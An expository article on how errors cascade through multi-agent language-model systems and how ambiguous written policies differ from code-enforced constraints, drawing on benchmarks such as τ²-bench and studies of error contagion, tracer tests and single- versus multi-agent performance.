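# Cascading errors and ambiguous policies in multi-agent language-model systems, and how explicit constraints are enforced

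## How teams of agents work and where their rules sit

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of programs, each built around a large language model, that divide a task and pass their results to one another. Organisations have started to use these systems for customer service, research and routine office work. They typically have two problems. One program can build on another's mistake, so that a small early error leads to a wrong action several steps later. The programs also work under rules written in ordinary prose, often like those companies write for human staff, and these rules can allow more than one course of action. Engineers have responded in part by moving rules into code that can stop a forbidden action before it happens.

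### Agents, tool calls and handoffs

A language model on its own produces only text. An agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools and act on the results. The software around the model sends it a description of the task and a list of functions it may request. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run one of these functions. The software runs the function, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or hands the work on. Some tools only read data, such as a reservation. A mistaken call to a tool that writes data, for instance by moving a passenger to another flight or issuing a refund, changes a real record.

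*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls in advance. An agent's next step depends on the result of its previous step. This makes agents more flexible than workflows and harder to predict, though errors can spread through either.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages or share state while working on one task. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. That output is often a digest, such as a short form or a one-line verdict, and the receiving agent may not see the conversation behind it. According to Reid and colleagues, such systems arise when departments automate their own work separately and then find that their agents need to communicate. For example, an agent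 that processes new hires has to coordinate with one that sets up computer accounts. A customer-service department may also use separate agents for triage, troubleshooting and escalation.

### Four ways to connect them

The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which each agent hands its output to the next and nothing prompts a later agent to recheck the original source. Reid and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a hypothetical manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads a bar chart, reading 10,500 units as 105,000. The procurement agent relies on the forecast and places rush orders for ten times the material the company needs, and the agent that schedules the factory receives the same wrong figure.

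In a star arrangement, a central agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The other agents report only to the orchestrator. They generally cannot see the whole task, so a poor division of the work damages all the work that follows. But the orchestrator sees every result, so it is well placed to compare them.

In an all-to-all arrangement, any agent can message any other, and there is no central agent. Reid and colleagues call this a collaborative swarm and suggest it for open-ended problems, such as diagnosing an infrastructure failure from several technical angles. Frequent discussion gives the agents many chances to correct one another, but they can also repeat a false statement until they appear to agree on it.

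Finally, several workers can attempt the same task without seeing each other's work, and an aggregator then takes a vote, averages the answers or picks one. This can cancel out individual mistakes, just as combining several statistical models often gives better results than using any one of them. The gain depends on the workers making different mistakes, and agents that run on the same model may well fail on the same inputs. Real systems mix these arrangements, for example by using a small star as one step of a chain.

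### Where the written policy sits

The written policy is the set of rules, in ordinary language, for what agents may do. It usually sits in the prompt, the text the software gives the model before the conversation starts. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service agents, prints its whole prompt, which is a few lines of general instruction followed by the simulated company's full policy. One sentence covers compliance: "Try to be helpful and always follow the policy."

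For many of the airline rules, the model is the only safeguard. The section on changing flights includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent", where the API is the interface through which tool calls reach the booking system. A forbidden change therefore goes through as easily as a permitted one. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, calls an agent in this position the "sole enforcer" of the rules. To comply, the model has to find the right clause in a long document, apply it to the right facts, and keep applying it many turns into a conversation.

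Barres and colleagues rewrote the technical-support policy of a simulated telecom company as explicit step-by-step procedures, and the two models they tested on it did slightly better in ordinary use. But the more detailed policy made the models do worse when they already had the correct sequence of actions. A policy in a prompt is one of several influences on a model's output, and its effect depends on what else the prompt contains.

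The alternative is a check in code between the model and the tool. A rule enforced this way is a hard constraint, meaning that a forbidden call does not run whatever the model outputs, and the component that does the checking is a guard. For example, when a model requests a flight change, the guard reads the reservation number in the request, looks up the cabin class in the database, and either lets the call through or returns a refusal with a reason. The simulated shop in τ²-bench has such checks inside its tools. Its cancellation tool rejects any order whose status is not "pending". Cao counted 32 such checks in the shop's tools and 18 in the airline's. To write a guard, someone must first state the rule precisely in terms of data the code can read, and a badly written check will also block actions that the policy permits.

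### An airline service desk

A hypothetical airline service desk has four agents. The intake agent talks to the passenger and records the facts of the request. The eligibility agent checks those facts against the policy and gives a verdict. The booking agent makes the tool calls that change reservations, and the compensation agent decides whether the airline owes the passenger a certificate. The desk's rules come from the airline policy that Barres and colleagues published. One clause is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Another is that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights", provided the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip.

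A passenger with a basic economy ticket asks to move from Thursday to Friday. The intake agent records the cabin as "economy". The eligibility agent approves the change because economy tickets can change flights. The booking agent makes the change and the booking system accepts it. This breaks the airline's rule against changing basic economy flights, although both later agents applied the policy properly to the information they received. If the intake agent had written "business" and the passenger had complained of a delay, the compensation agent might also have issued a certificate, since business travellers qualify for one and an uninsured regular member in economy does not.

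Now suppose the intake agent gets everything right. The passenger has a basic economy ticket, learns that the flight cannot be changed, and offers to pay for an upgrade to economy and change the flight afterwards. On a lenient reading of the policy this is allowed, because the upgraded ticket is an economy ticket and economy tickets can be modified. On a strict reading, the cabin clause permits an upgrade only if the flights stay the same, so the passenger cannot use one to get round the ban. An agent that follows the reading the airline didn't intend will either sell a forbidden change or refuse a permitted one and leave a willing customer booked on the wrong day.

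A team can apply both readings of a policy in the same case. For example, the eligibility agent approves the plan on the lenient reading. The booking agent upgrades the cabin and charges the fare difference, then refuses the flight change on the strict reading. The passenger has paid more for a seat on a flight she cannot take, although no agent made a factual error.

### Why the two faults need different remedies

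The wrong cabin class is an error because the reservation record shows the correct answer and the intake agent missed it. An error cascade occurs when such an error spreads to other agents that rely on it. The upgrade question is an ambiguity because the policy text gives no single correct answer. Cao calls this a policy loophole, a point where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the written text alone.

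Better information and more checking can reduce errors. The booking agent can read the cabin class from the database just before it acts, or the intake agent can pass on the reservation number without the description. Another agent can compare the handoff with the record. A more capable model may also misread less often.

None of this settles the upgrade question, where the record was already correct. Five agents that vote on it will produce the majority's reading of the policy, which is poor evidence of what the airline intended. A stronger model may argue for its choice more persuasively, but it has the same text to work from. Someone with authority over the policy needs to decide what it means, and one added sentence would be enough to record the decision. Until then, the desk can refer such requests to a member of staff.

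A programmer who writes the guard before anyone has decided which reading of the policy applies will make that decision by accident. A guard that checks the passenger's current cabin allows the upgraded ticket and so enforces the lenient reading, while one that checks the fare originally bought enforces the strict reading. Either guard will run reliably, so people may not notice that nobody chose the rule.

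### τ²-bench and τ³-bench

Much of the evidence on whether agents follow written policies comes from τ²-bench, which the customer-service software company Sierra released with academic collaborators in 2025. In each task, the agent talks with a customer simulated by a language model with a script, and can call tools that read and change a mock database. The benchmark has 50 airline, 115 retail and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode, and the agent has to guide the customer through the repair. Because each task involves only one agent, the benchmark measures how well a single agent keeps to a policy and doesn't test handoffs between agents like those at the desk described above.

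Scoring depends mainly on results. In the airline and retail domains, a program compares the final database with the one a reference solution would produce and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task requires. Telecom tasks pass if the final state meets set conditions, such as restored phone service. This method is objective and takes little effort to run, but it allows only one correct outcome per task. An agent that takes the other defensible reading of an ambiguous clause therefore fails, which according to Cao can happen on seven of the 50 airline tasks.

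The simulated customer also adds noise. Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations, and in 13 the customer model had made a mistake serious enough to prevent success. The rate in telecom was 6%, probably because the phone's tools leave the customer model less room to improvise.

The successor, τ³-bench, came out in 2026. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement, it adds tests of spoken conversation, corrects older tasks, and includes a banking domain in which the agent must find the rules among 698 documents. The best model at release completed about 25% of the banking tasks. That rose only to 40% when Sierra supplied exactly the documents each task needed, so having the right rules in the prompt was often not enough. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* page lists 375 tasks in four domains for the text version. The corrections changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks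 but, as Cao points out, did not change the wording of the airline policy.

There are other reasons to be careful with older scores. Princeton HAL keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, which predate τ²-bench, and its *Benchmark* page says it removed the rest for wrong answer keys, unclear instructions or similar faults. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* entry now marks τ²-bench as saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the top for it to separate them. GPT-4.1's 2025 score of 56% on the airline tasks therefore doesn't represent current leading models.

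### Measuring consistency with pass^k

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks every time. The measure pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly in all of k independent attempts. Suppose an agent tries ten tasks four times each, and succeeds all four times on five tasks, twice on three, and never on two. It succeeds in 26 of 40 attempts, so pass^1 is 65%. It succeeds every time on five of the ten tasks, so pass^4 is 50%.

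For k between one and the number of attempts, a task with c successes in n attempts contributes C(c, k) / C(n, k) to pass^k, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task with two successes in four attempts contributes 1/6 to pass^2, since only one of the six possible pairs of attempts contains two successes. The ten tasks together give a pass^2 of 55%.

An agent with a 65% chance of success on every task would have the same pass^1, but its expected pass^4 would be about 18% (0.65⁴). Similarly, in the tests by Barres and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on airline and telecom tasks in single attempts, but its telecom score fell faster as k rose. An evaluation that runs each task once cannot detect such differences in reliability over repeated attempts. *Prefix Executability* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its single runs of 164 airline and retail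 tasks from τ³-bench.

The similar-looking pass@k is much easier to satisfy, because it counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use in software products, Kimi-K3 had the highest average score of the 11 models. It solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 58.8% all three times. The lower figure is the relevant one for an agent that changes live bookings, because an airline cannot rerun a passenger's request and keep the best result.

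A low pass^k does not show which kind of fault caused it. In Cao's results for one airline task that depends on the upgrade clause, GPT-5 succeeded in two of four attempts, Kimi-K2-Thinking in three and Mistral-Large-3 in one. All three score zero on that task at pass^4, as they would if they had occasionally misread the cabin class.

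## Measuring how an error spreads from one agent to the next

### The product rule

The simplest way to estimate how errors build up in a team is to multiply the success rates of its steps. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step goes right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. The task then succeeds 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. A checker that catches and repairs 80% of the errors cuts the error rate at each step from 5% to 1%, which raises the success rate to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

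The product rule assumes that steps fail independently, but in practice some requests are hard for every agent. Suppose no step fails on half the requests, and each step succeeds 90% of the time on the other half. An average step still succeeds 95% of the time, so the product rule predicts that a ten-step task will succeed 60% of the time. It actually succeeds 67% of the time, because the failures are concentrated in the hard half.

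The same thing happens when an engineer takes the 95% from the logs of a running system. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent typically accepts a flawed input as a valid premise, where a human colleague might question it. If the airline desk gets one cabin class wrong, the eligibility verdict and the booking will be wrong too, and the logs will contain three failures from one mistake. To use the rule, an engineer should measure each agent on correct input.

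Shared failures make the rule too optimistic for safeguards. Three agents that err independently and are each right 95% of the time would produce a correct majority 99.3% of the time. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a test of this kind of voting with three copies of one agent. The vote protected the system against the weakest copy but did not clearly do better than the best one.

Successive checks can overlap in the same way. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, altered 346 figures in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports, each seeing only the previous agent's text. Without checks, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report. They then compared the numbers with the source at each of the three handoffs. The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the false figures, so by the product rule, 10.6% should have survived, but 16.2% did.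 Singh and Pawar blame number formats that the checks failed to recognise, but their results also show heavy overlap. All three checks together caught 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first check alone, whereas independent checks would have caught about 89%.

The product rule also assumes that no agent repairs an earlier error. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of making a new error and a 20% chance of repairing one it inherits. After ten steps the result is wrong about 19% of the time, compared with 40% under the product rule, and the figure never passes 20% however long the chain is. Real teams of agents sometimes recover. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or truncated messages between agents. About 80% of the 15,882 faults that took effect ended in a failed task, but 1,457 runs succeeded even though the fault had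 visibly changed the agents' later work.

### A contagion model

A better model needs to include recovery and the network of who reads whose messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) borrow such a model from the study of epidemics to follow a single false claim through a team that works in rounds. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

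Each agent i has an adoption probability sᵢ(t), the chance that it has adopted the claim at round t. The average of these probabilities over the team is the coverage, S(t). A table A records the connections: the entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent j's output becomes part of agent i's input, and 0 otherwise. Two further numbers describe the agents' behaviour:

- The transmission rate β is the chance that one message from an agent that has adopted the claim leads the receiver to adopt it too.
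- The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether through a correction, a check or simple forgetting.

In one round, neighbour j passes the claim to agent i with probability βsⱼ(t), and fails to do so with probability 1 − βsⱼ(t). If the neighbours' attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms. One minus that product is the chance that at least one succeeds. This gives the update:

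sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

The first part covers an agent that had already adopted the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that newly adopts it from a neighbour.

In an all-to-all team, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. An agent with one neighbour that has certainly adopted the claim has a 0.37 chance of adopting it in the next round. With three such neighbours, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or about 0.75. In a team of five where one agent starts with the claim, coverage rises from 20% to about 49% after one round and 78% after two. Much of the spread comes from repetition, because each agent that adopts the claim becomes another source for the rest.

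The model also gives a condition for early growth. While adoption is rare, the chance of picking up the claim is roughly β times the sum of the neighbours' adoption probabilities. Each round then multiplies the list of probabilities by the matrix (1 − δ)I + βA, where I is the identity matrix. The dominant growth factor is (1 − δ) + βρ(A). Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the network, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. It describes how fast the number of routes through the network multiplies as the routes get longer. The claim spreads at first if this factor exceeds 1, which means:

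βρ(A) > δ

For five agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 4, so βρ(A) is 1.48, far above the recovery rate of 0.025. For a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, ρ(A) is 2.

The close match between the fitted and observed curves is weaker evidence than it appears. Xie and colleagues ran 20 trials of five rounds for each arrangement, so each fit uses two adjustable numbers to match four points on a rising curve. The claim in these trials was a meaningless random codeword, so the estimate of 0.37 measures how readily agents copied a string of characters. A false statement about a refund could spread more or less easily. Xie and colleagues describe the growth condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

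### Why the threshold fails for a one-way chain

The appendix of *From Spark to Fire* defines the chain as five agents in which each sends messages only to the next. All the nonzero entries of A therefore lie on one side of the diagonal, so all its eigenvalues are zero and ρ(A) is zero. Since βρ(A) is also zero, it can never exceed δ. The condition therefore predicts no growth, but coverage in this chain reached 92%.

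The condition concerns self-sustaining growth, which requires messages to return to agents that can pass them on again. In a chain, the error stops at the end, but it can affect every agent on the way. The paper's estimated transmission rate for the chain is 0.92. At that rate, with a single chance to spread at each handoff, an error at the first agent would reach the fifth 72% of the time (0.92⁴).

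*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) derives a similar threshold, with the usual requirement that the network be irreducible, meaning that every agent can reach every other. A one-way chain does not meet this requirement. Adding a single reply link raises ρ(A) from 0 to 1 and puts the chain above the threshold at almost any plausible transmission rate. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, however, a chain with randomly added reply links finished with slightly lower coverage (82%) than the chain without them. A value below the threshold therefore does not show that a pipeline is safe.

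For one-way systems, it is more useful to add up the error's effects along each path to the final result. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, do this by measuring how much each agent's output changes when its input contains an error. Suppose an error in the airline desk's intake record changes the eligibility verdict by 0.6 on some scale, and each unit of change in the verdict changes the booking by 0.5. The effect along that path is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the booking agent also reads the intake record directly, and this changes the booking by another 0.2, the total effect is 0.5. The method can handle a limited number of feedback rounds by treating each turn an agent takes as a separate point on the path.

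Yu and colleagues tested this method on six arrangements of agents. The predicted effects ranked the test conditions in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. A direct statistical fit from the initial error to the final one reached 0.47. The method predicted the sizes of the effects less reliably than their ranking, so it is better suited to finding the most exposed part of a system than to forecasting a failure rate.

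### Planted errors in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted a false claim in teams built with six widely used software frameworks. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Each team had three or four agents, with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. The LangChain and MetaGPT teams were arranged as chains, the LangGraph and CrewAI teams as stars, and the AutoGen and CAMEL teams as all-to-all groups.

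In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, adoption averaged 89.2% and varied widely between runs. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but they did not reliably stop the spread.

The method of planting the error made this result more likely. The researchers put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, the part of the prompt that the developer writes. Developers train models to follow these instructions, so the first agent was likely to accept the notice. The experiment therefore shows how far an error travels once an agent has accepted it, but gives little evidence of how often agents accept errors. Elsewhere in the paper, Xie and colleagues report that a false claim inserted plainly into an ordinary message almost never reached the final result in most settings.

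In the two star frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached 100% adoption, while an error planted in a worker reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A worker's error can reach the others only if the central agent passes it on. If these rates are shares of the four agents, as in the main experiment, they are lower than the 25% that would result if the affected worker always used the false claim and no other agent did. In many runs, that worker probably ignored the claim or never received a task. In a star, the central agent's instructions and summaries are the first place to look for errors that could affect the whole team.

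A third experiment varied when the error was corrected. The researchers counted "polluted rounds", a measure of how much erroneous material the team had produced before someone stepped in. The count was 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that teams become harder to correct over time. But the count covers only what happened before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if every late correction worked perfectly. It does give a fair idea of how much work someone would need to redo. At the airline desk, correcting a cabin class before the eligibility check takes one edit, while correcting it after the booking means reversing a flight change and a payment.

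A smaller experiment by Niu and colleagues produced much less spread. They connected six copies of the model grok-4.3 in three networks, from a ring to an all-to-all group, and gave one copy a false claim about an invented two-option task. In each network, a third of the agents that received the claim directly from that copy adopted it. In the all-to-all group, this meant an average of 1.67 new adopters. In a simple contagion model, a figure above one would lead to further growth, but in the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, final adoption among the other agents was also a third. High adoption is therefore not a general property of agent teams, and an estimate of β from one model and task may be badly wrong for another.

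### Chains in which later agents improved the answer

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors became less common along a chain of agents. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They planted no errors in these runs. The first agent answered a question, and each later agent read the question and all earlier answers before writing its own version.

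The researchers gave each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more unsupported or false content. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy hardly changed.

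Hallucination and accuracy can fall together partly because of how answers are scored. A program splits each answer into separate claims, compares them with a list of reference facts, and combines the result with a language model's judgment. A true claim that resembles nothing on the list still scores badly in the comparison, so an agent can improve the score by deleting it. When the researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next, they classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, and 11.4% as having disappeared. A further 3.8% were true claims that a later agent had distorted or needlessly removed.

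Some of the improvement may also reflect a change of model, because the published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main runs and that LLaMA-3-70B always wrote last in the three-agent chains. In a separate comparison of model orders, chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had averaged about 0.418 when it wrote first, so working from earlier answers seems to have helped, but the gain was a little over half of what the main result suggests.

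The study's plan also included planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but the paper gives no results for them. The paper therefore supports only the conclusion that two or three agents can improve a general-knowledge answer when all of them can see the question.

### Why both results can hold

The agents in the two studies had different jobs. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* rewrote an answer to the same question, so any false statement was part of the text they had to improve. In the other study, an architect agent that received a notice about a data source had to design something that used the source, so it relied on the notice and had no particular reason to examine it. The handoffs at the airline desk are like the architect's, since the booking agent's job is to carry out the eligibility verdict.

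The agents also differed in how they could check for errors. A model has usually learned enough about photosynthesis to recognise a false statement about it, and can tell from the original question what the answer should cover. But an agent working on an ordinary programming task can't tell from the task that a notice about a data source is out of date.

In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of access to the original problem. They divided 120 arithmetic word problems among four agents in a chain and planted a wrong intermediate result in the first agent's output. At first, each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. The researchers then gave the original problem to one, two or all three of the later agents. They measured retention, the chain's accuracy with the error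 divided by its accuracy without it.

Qwen3-14B's retention rose from 37% when no later agent saw the problem to 69% when all three did. Two other models improved from 29% and 23% to about 71%. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, did so poorly without a planted error that adding one did no detectable harm. Most of the gain came from showing the problem to the first agent after the error. When the researchers replaced the words of the problem with blanks, Qwen3-14B's retention dropped to 22%, so the benefit came from the problem's content and not from a longer prompt.

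Giving the later agents all the earlier messages did not have the same effect, because those messages contained the error and left out the original problem. A team may therefore share its full conversation history and still give no agent an independent way to check the first message. At the airline desk, the reservation record is the equivalent of the original problem.

But access to contradicting evidence may not be enough to stop an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors that arose naturally in 95 failed runs. The error typically passed through five recorded steps before its effect was visible. In 90% of the sampled runs of Magentic-One, a star-shaped system, the agents had evidence that contradicted the error and did not use it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, but it shows that natural errors can spread as planted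 ones do.

The damage also depends on how many agents receive the original error. Yu and colleagues planted errors in tasks that required facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when every agent received the error as part of the shared input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. An out-of-date policy in every agent's prompt is therefore likely to do more damage than a mistake in one agent's notes.

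Finally, the studies measure different things. Xie and colleagues follow one false claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues average over all the claims in an answer. A chain can improve the average and still preserve an error that leads to a wrong action. For example, if later agents correct five small mistakes in a passenger's file but leave the wrong cabin class, the airline still makes a forbidden change. In *Hallucination Cascade*, 21.3% of the tracked claims were false statements that survived unchanged, and another 7.3% became worse. When a team of agents ends its work with a tool call, following a single claim gives a better idea of the likely harm.

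### Running a tracer test

The results depend heavily on the task, the model and what information the agents can access, so a team should measure how errors spread in its own system. It can do this with a tracer test, planting a known error in a test copy of the system and following it from agent to agent.

The error should be plausible, specific and easy to verify. At the airline desk, a tester could change "basic economy" to "economy" in the intake agent's handoff whenever a passenger asks for a different flight. The reservation record shows the correct fare class, and the error should lead to one identifiable forbidden booking. The handoff is a better place for the error than the system instructions because a real mistake by the intake agent would appear there. A meaningless codeword is still useful for a first trial because it shows which agents receive which text.

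Testing with several errors is better than testing with one, because some errors are easier to spot. Singh and Pawar found that language models noticed 71% to 98% of their altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, many of which were still believable. A test with only glaring errors will make the team of agents look safer than it is. The tester should also log every change, as Singh and Pawar did, so that others can repeat the test.

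Each request then needs two runs, one clean and one with the planted error, with the same models, settings and starting database. Without the clean run, the tester can't tell whether a wrong booking came from the planted error or would have happened anyway. Zhou and colleagues sent their clean messages through the same interception software without changing them, so the software couldn't explain any difference between the runs. They also checked whether each planted error had reached the receiving agent, because some runs ended before that point and counting them as successful resistance would have understated the spread.

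At every handoff, the tester records whether the agent received the error, relied on it, rejected it or corrected it. A text search can miss reliance on the error, because the eligibility agent may write "change approved" without mentioning the cabin, even though its verdict depends on the wrong one. The tester can ask whether the output would still make sense if the false claim were removed. A language model can do much of this scoring, but a person should check a sample. Yu and colleagues compared their chosen scoring model with two stronger ones and found good agreement on factual errors (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but less on hallucinations (0.60).

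The tester should also compare the final database with the correct result, as τ²-bench does, since error logs can miss the damage. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 20.7% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign of a problem. The share was 76.2% for messages that arrived with part of their content missing.

Planting the same error at the orchestrator, at a worker and at a later handoff shows which position does the most damage. Repeating the test after giving the booking agent the reservation record shows how much of the spread that change prevents. Each version needs its own clean runs, with no planted error, because extra information can also improve ordinary performance. In the experiment by Bu and colleagues, showing the original problem to the later agents raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 57% to 87% even in clean runs.

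About 100 pairs of runs for each condition is a reasonable start. Yu and colleagues found that their estimates varied far less with 100 measurements per agent than with five, and only slightly less again with 150. Estimates from 100 runs still carry considerable uncertainty. If an agent adopts the error in 30 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 22% to 40%. If it never adopts the error in 100 runs, the true rate could still be nearly 4%.

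*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that can plant faults in model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It produces matching records of the clean and altered runs, but the user still has to compare them.

To estimate real harm, the team also needs to know how often the original error occurs. Suppose the booking agent makes the forbidden change in 60 of 100 planted runs and in none of the clean ones. If the team reviews ordinary requests and finds that the intake agent misreads the cabin class for 2% of basic economy passengers, about 1.2% of flight-change requests from basic economy passengers will end in a forbidden booking.

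Records of ordinary runs can also give some information about how errors spread. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that uses past runs to estimate how an agent's risk of error depends on whether the agent before it was right or wrong. Testers don't have to plant errors, and the method covers errors they might not think of. But two agents can fail on the same request because both found it hard, and past runs alone can't distinguish this from an error that one agent passed to the other.

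## Deciding whether to use several agents and how to connect them

Errors can spread at each handoff, and each extra agent adds cost and delay. A team is therefore worth building only if it does the job better or faster than one agent with the same tools. A fair comparison also has to give both the same amount of computation. If a team makes four times as many model calls as a single agent, the single agent might do just as well with that many calls.

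### One agent against four kinds of team

The broadest comparison so far comes from researchers at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report 260 configurations in the current version, where a configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each built around three working agents:

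- In the independent team, the agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.
- The orchestrated team is a star, and its orchestrator can run as many as five rounds of work.
- In the all-to-all team, the agents debate for three rounds.
- The hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also message one another.

None of these is a one-way chain like the airline desk. The independent team also differs from a voting arrangement, so its results are not evidence against voting.

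All the arrangements had the same tools and task prompts, and used an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the orchestrated team 27.7, so the team's turns had to be much shorter. Token use was matched only on average, because Kim and colleagues describe no token limit for individual runs.

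The table gives their average success rates. The last column shows how the four teams compared with the single agent, as a relative change.

| Benchmark | Tools | One agent | With an orchestrator | Change across the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 5 | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across web pages) | 3 | 31.8% | 31.9% | −35% to +9.2% |
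| WorkBench (routine office tasks) | 16 | 62.9% | 62.1% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | 7 | 52.2% | 50.6% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8% | 28.2% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The mean change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%. Large gains and losses cancel out, so the mean is not useful for predicting the result on any particular task. The relative percentages also make the gains look bigger than the losses, even though, with an orchestrator, financial analysis gained 28 percentage points and PlanCraft lost 29.

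### Why financial analysis gained and crafting lost

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast with condensed records of runs on the two benchmarks. One PlanCraft task was to make a diorite wall. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the diorite onto the crafting grid and craft the wall. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took a single step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two assignments produced only messages, which used up tokens the team needed for planning. Most crafting tasks also have a fixed order because each step needs materials from the previous one.

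The financial example was a question about a merger. The single agent searched the news, then the company's regulatory filings, and then spent its third to seventh turns on further sequential searches, but its research was still not broad enough. In the team, one agent researched news and regulation, another examined the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. Each could start without the others' findings, and the orchestrator combined their three reports.

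Two examples the researchers chose can't prove the explanation, but the averages fit it. On the financial questions, even the independent team, whose members never communicated, did 57% better than a single agent. Covering more ground in parallel therefore seems to account for most of the 80.8% gain, and coordination for the rest.

### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure

People often cite this study for the claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated agents only 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so a team that failed on every task would have a failure rate only 1.87 times as high.

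Kim and colleagues define a separate, task-level measure for that comparison, which is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. The independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and the single agents on 46.6%, which gives:

(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18

The same calculation gives 1.01 for the orchestrated teams, which had a 46.3% success rate, and 0.98 for the all-to-all teams. Kim and colleagues report a task-level ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

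The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level estimates of how much extra work the agents did because of failures in coordination, based on the tokens in the records of runs. Wasted work matters for cost, but a team can waste a lot of work and still reach the right answer. The paper's introduction makes it easy to mistake 17.2 for a measure of errors in final answers, because it attributes the figure to unchecked mistakes that "cascade to the final output".

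The paper also reports factual error rates, which differ much less. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents, while teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer on average. This supports the milder claim that some form of cross-checking helps.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the trace-level amplification figure helps to predict success. It had no significant effect (p = 0.658) once their statistical model included the other measures of coordination, such as the number of extra turns. This is weak evidence either way, because they used one figure per arrangement for all six benchmarks, and with only five arrangements a model can hardly separate the effect of amplification from the other differences between them. A related term, which lets the effect vary with the single agent's success rate, was significant (p = 0.022).

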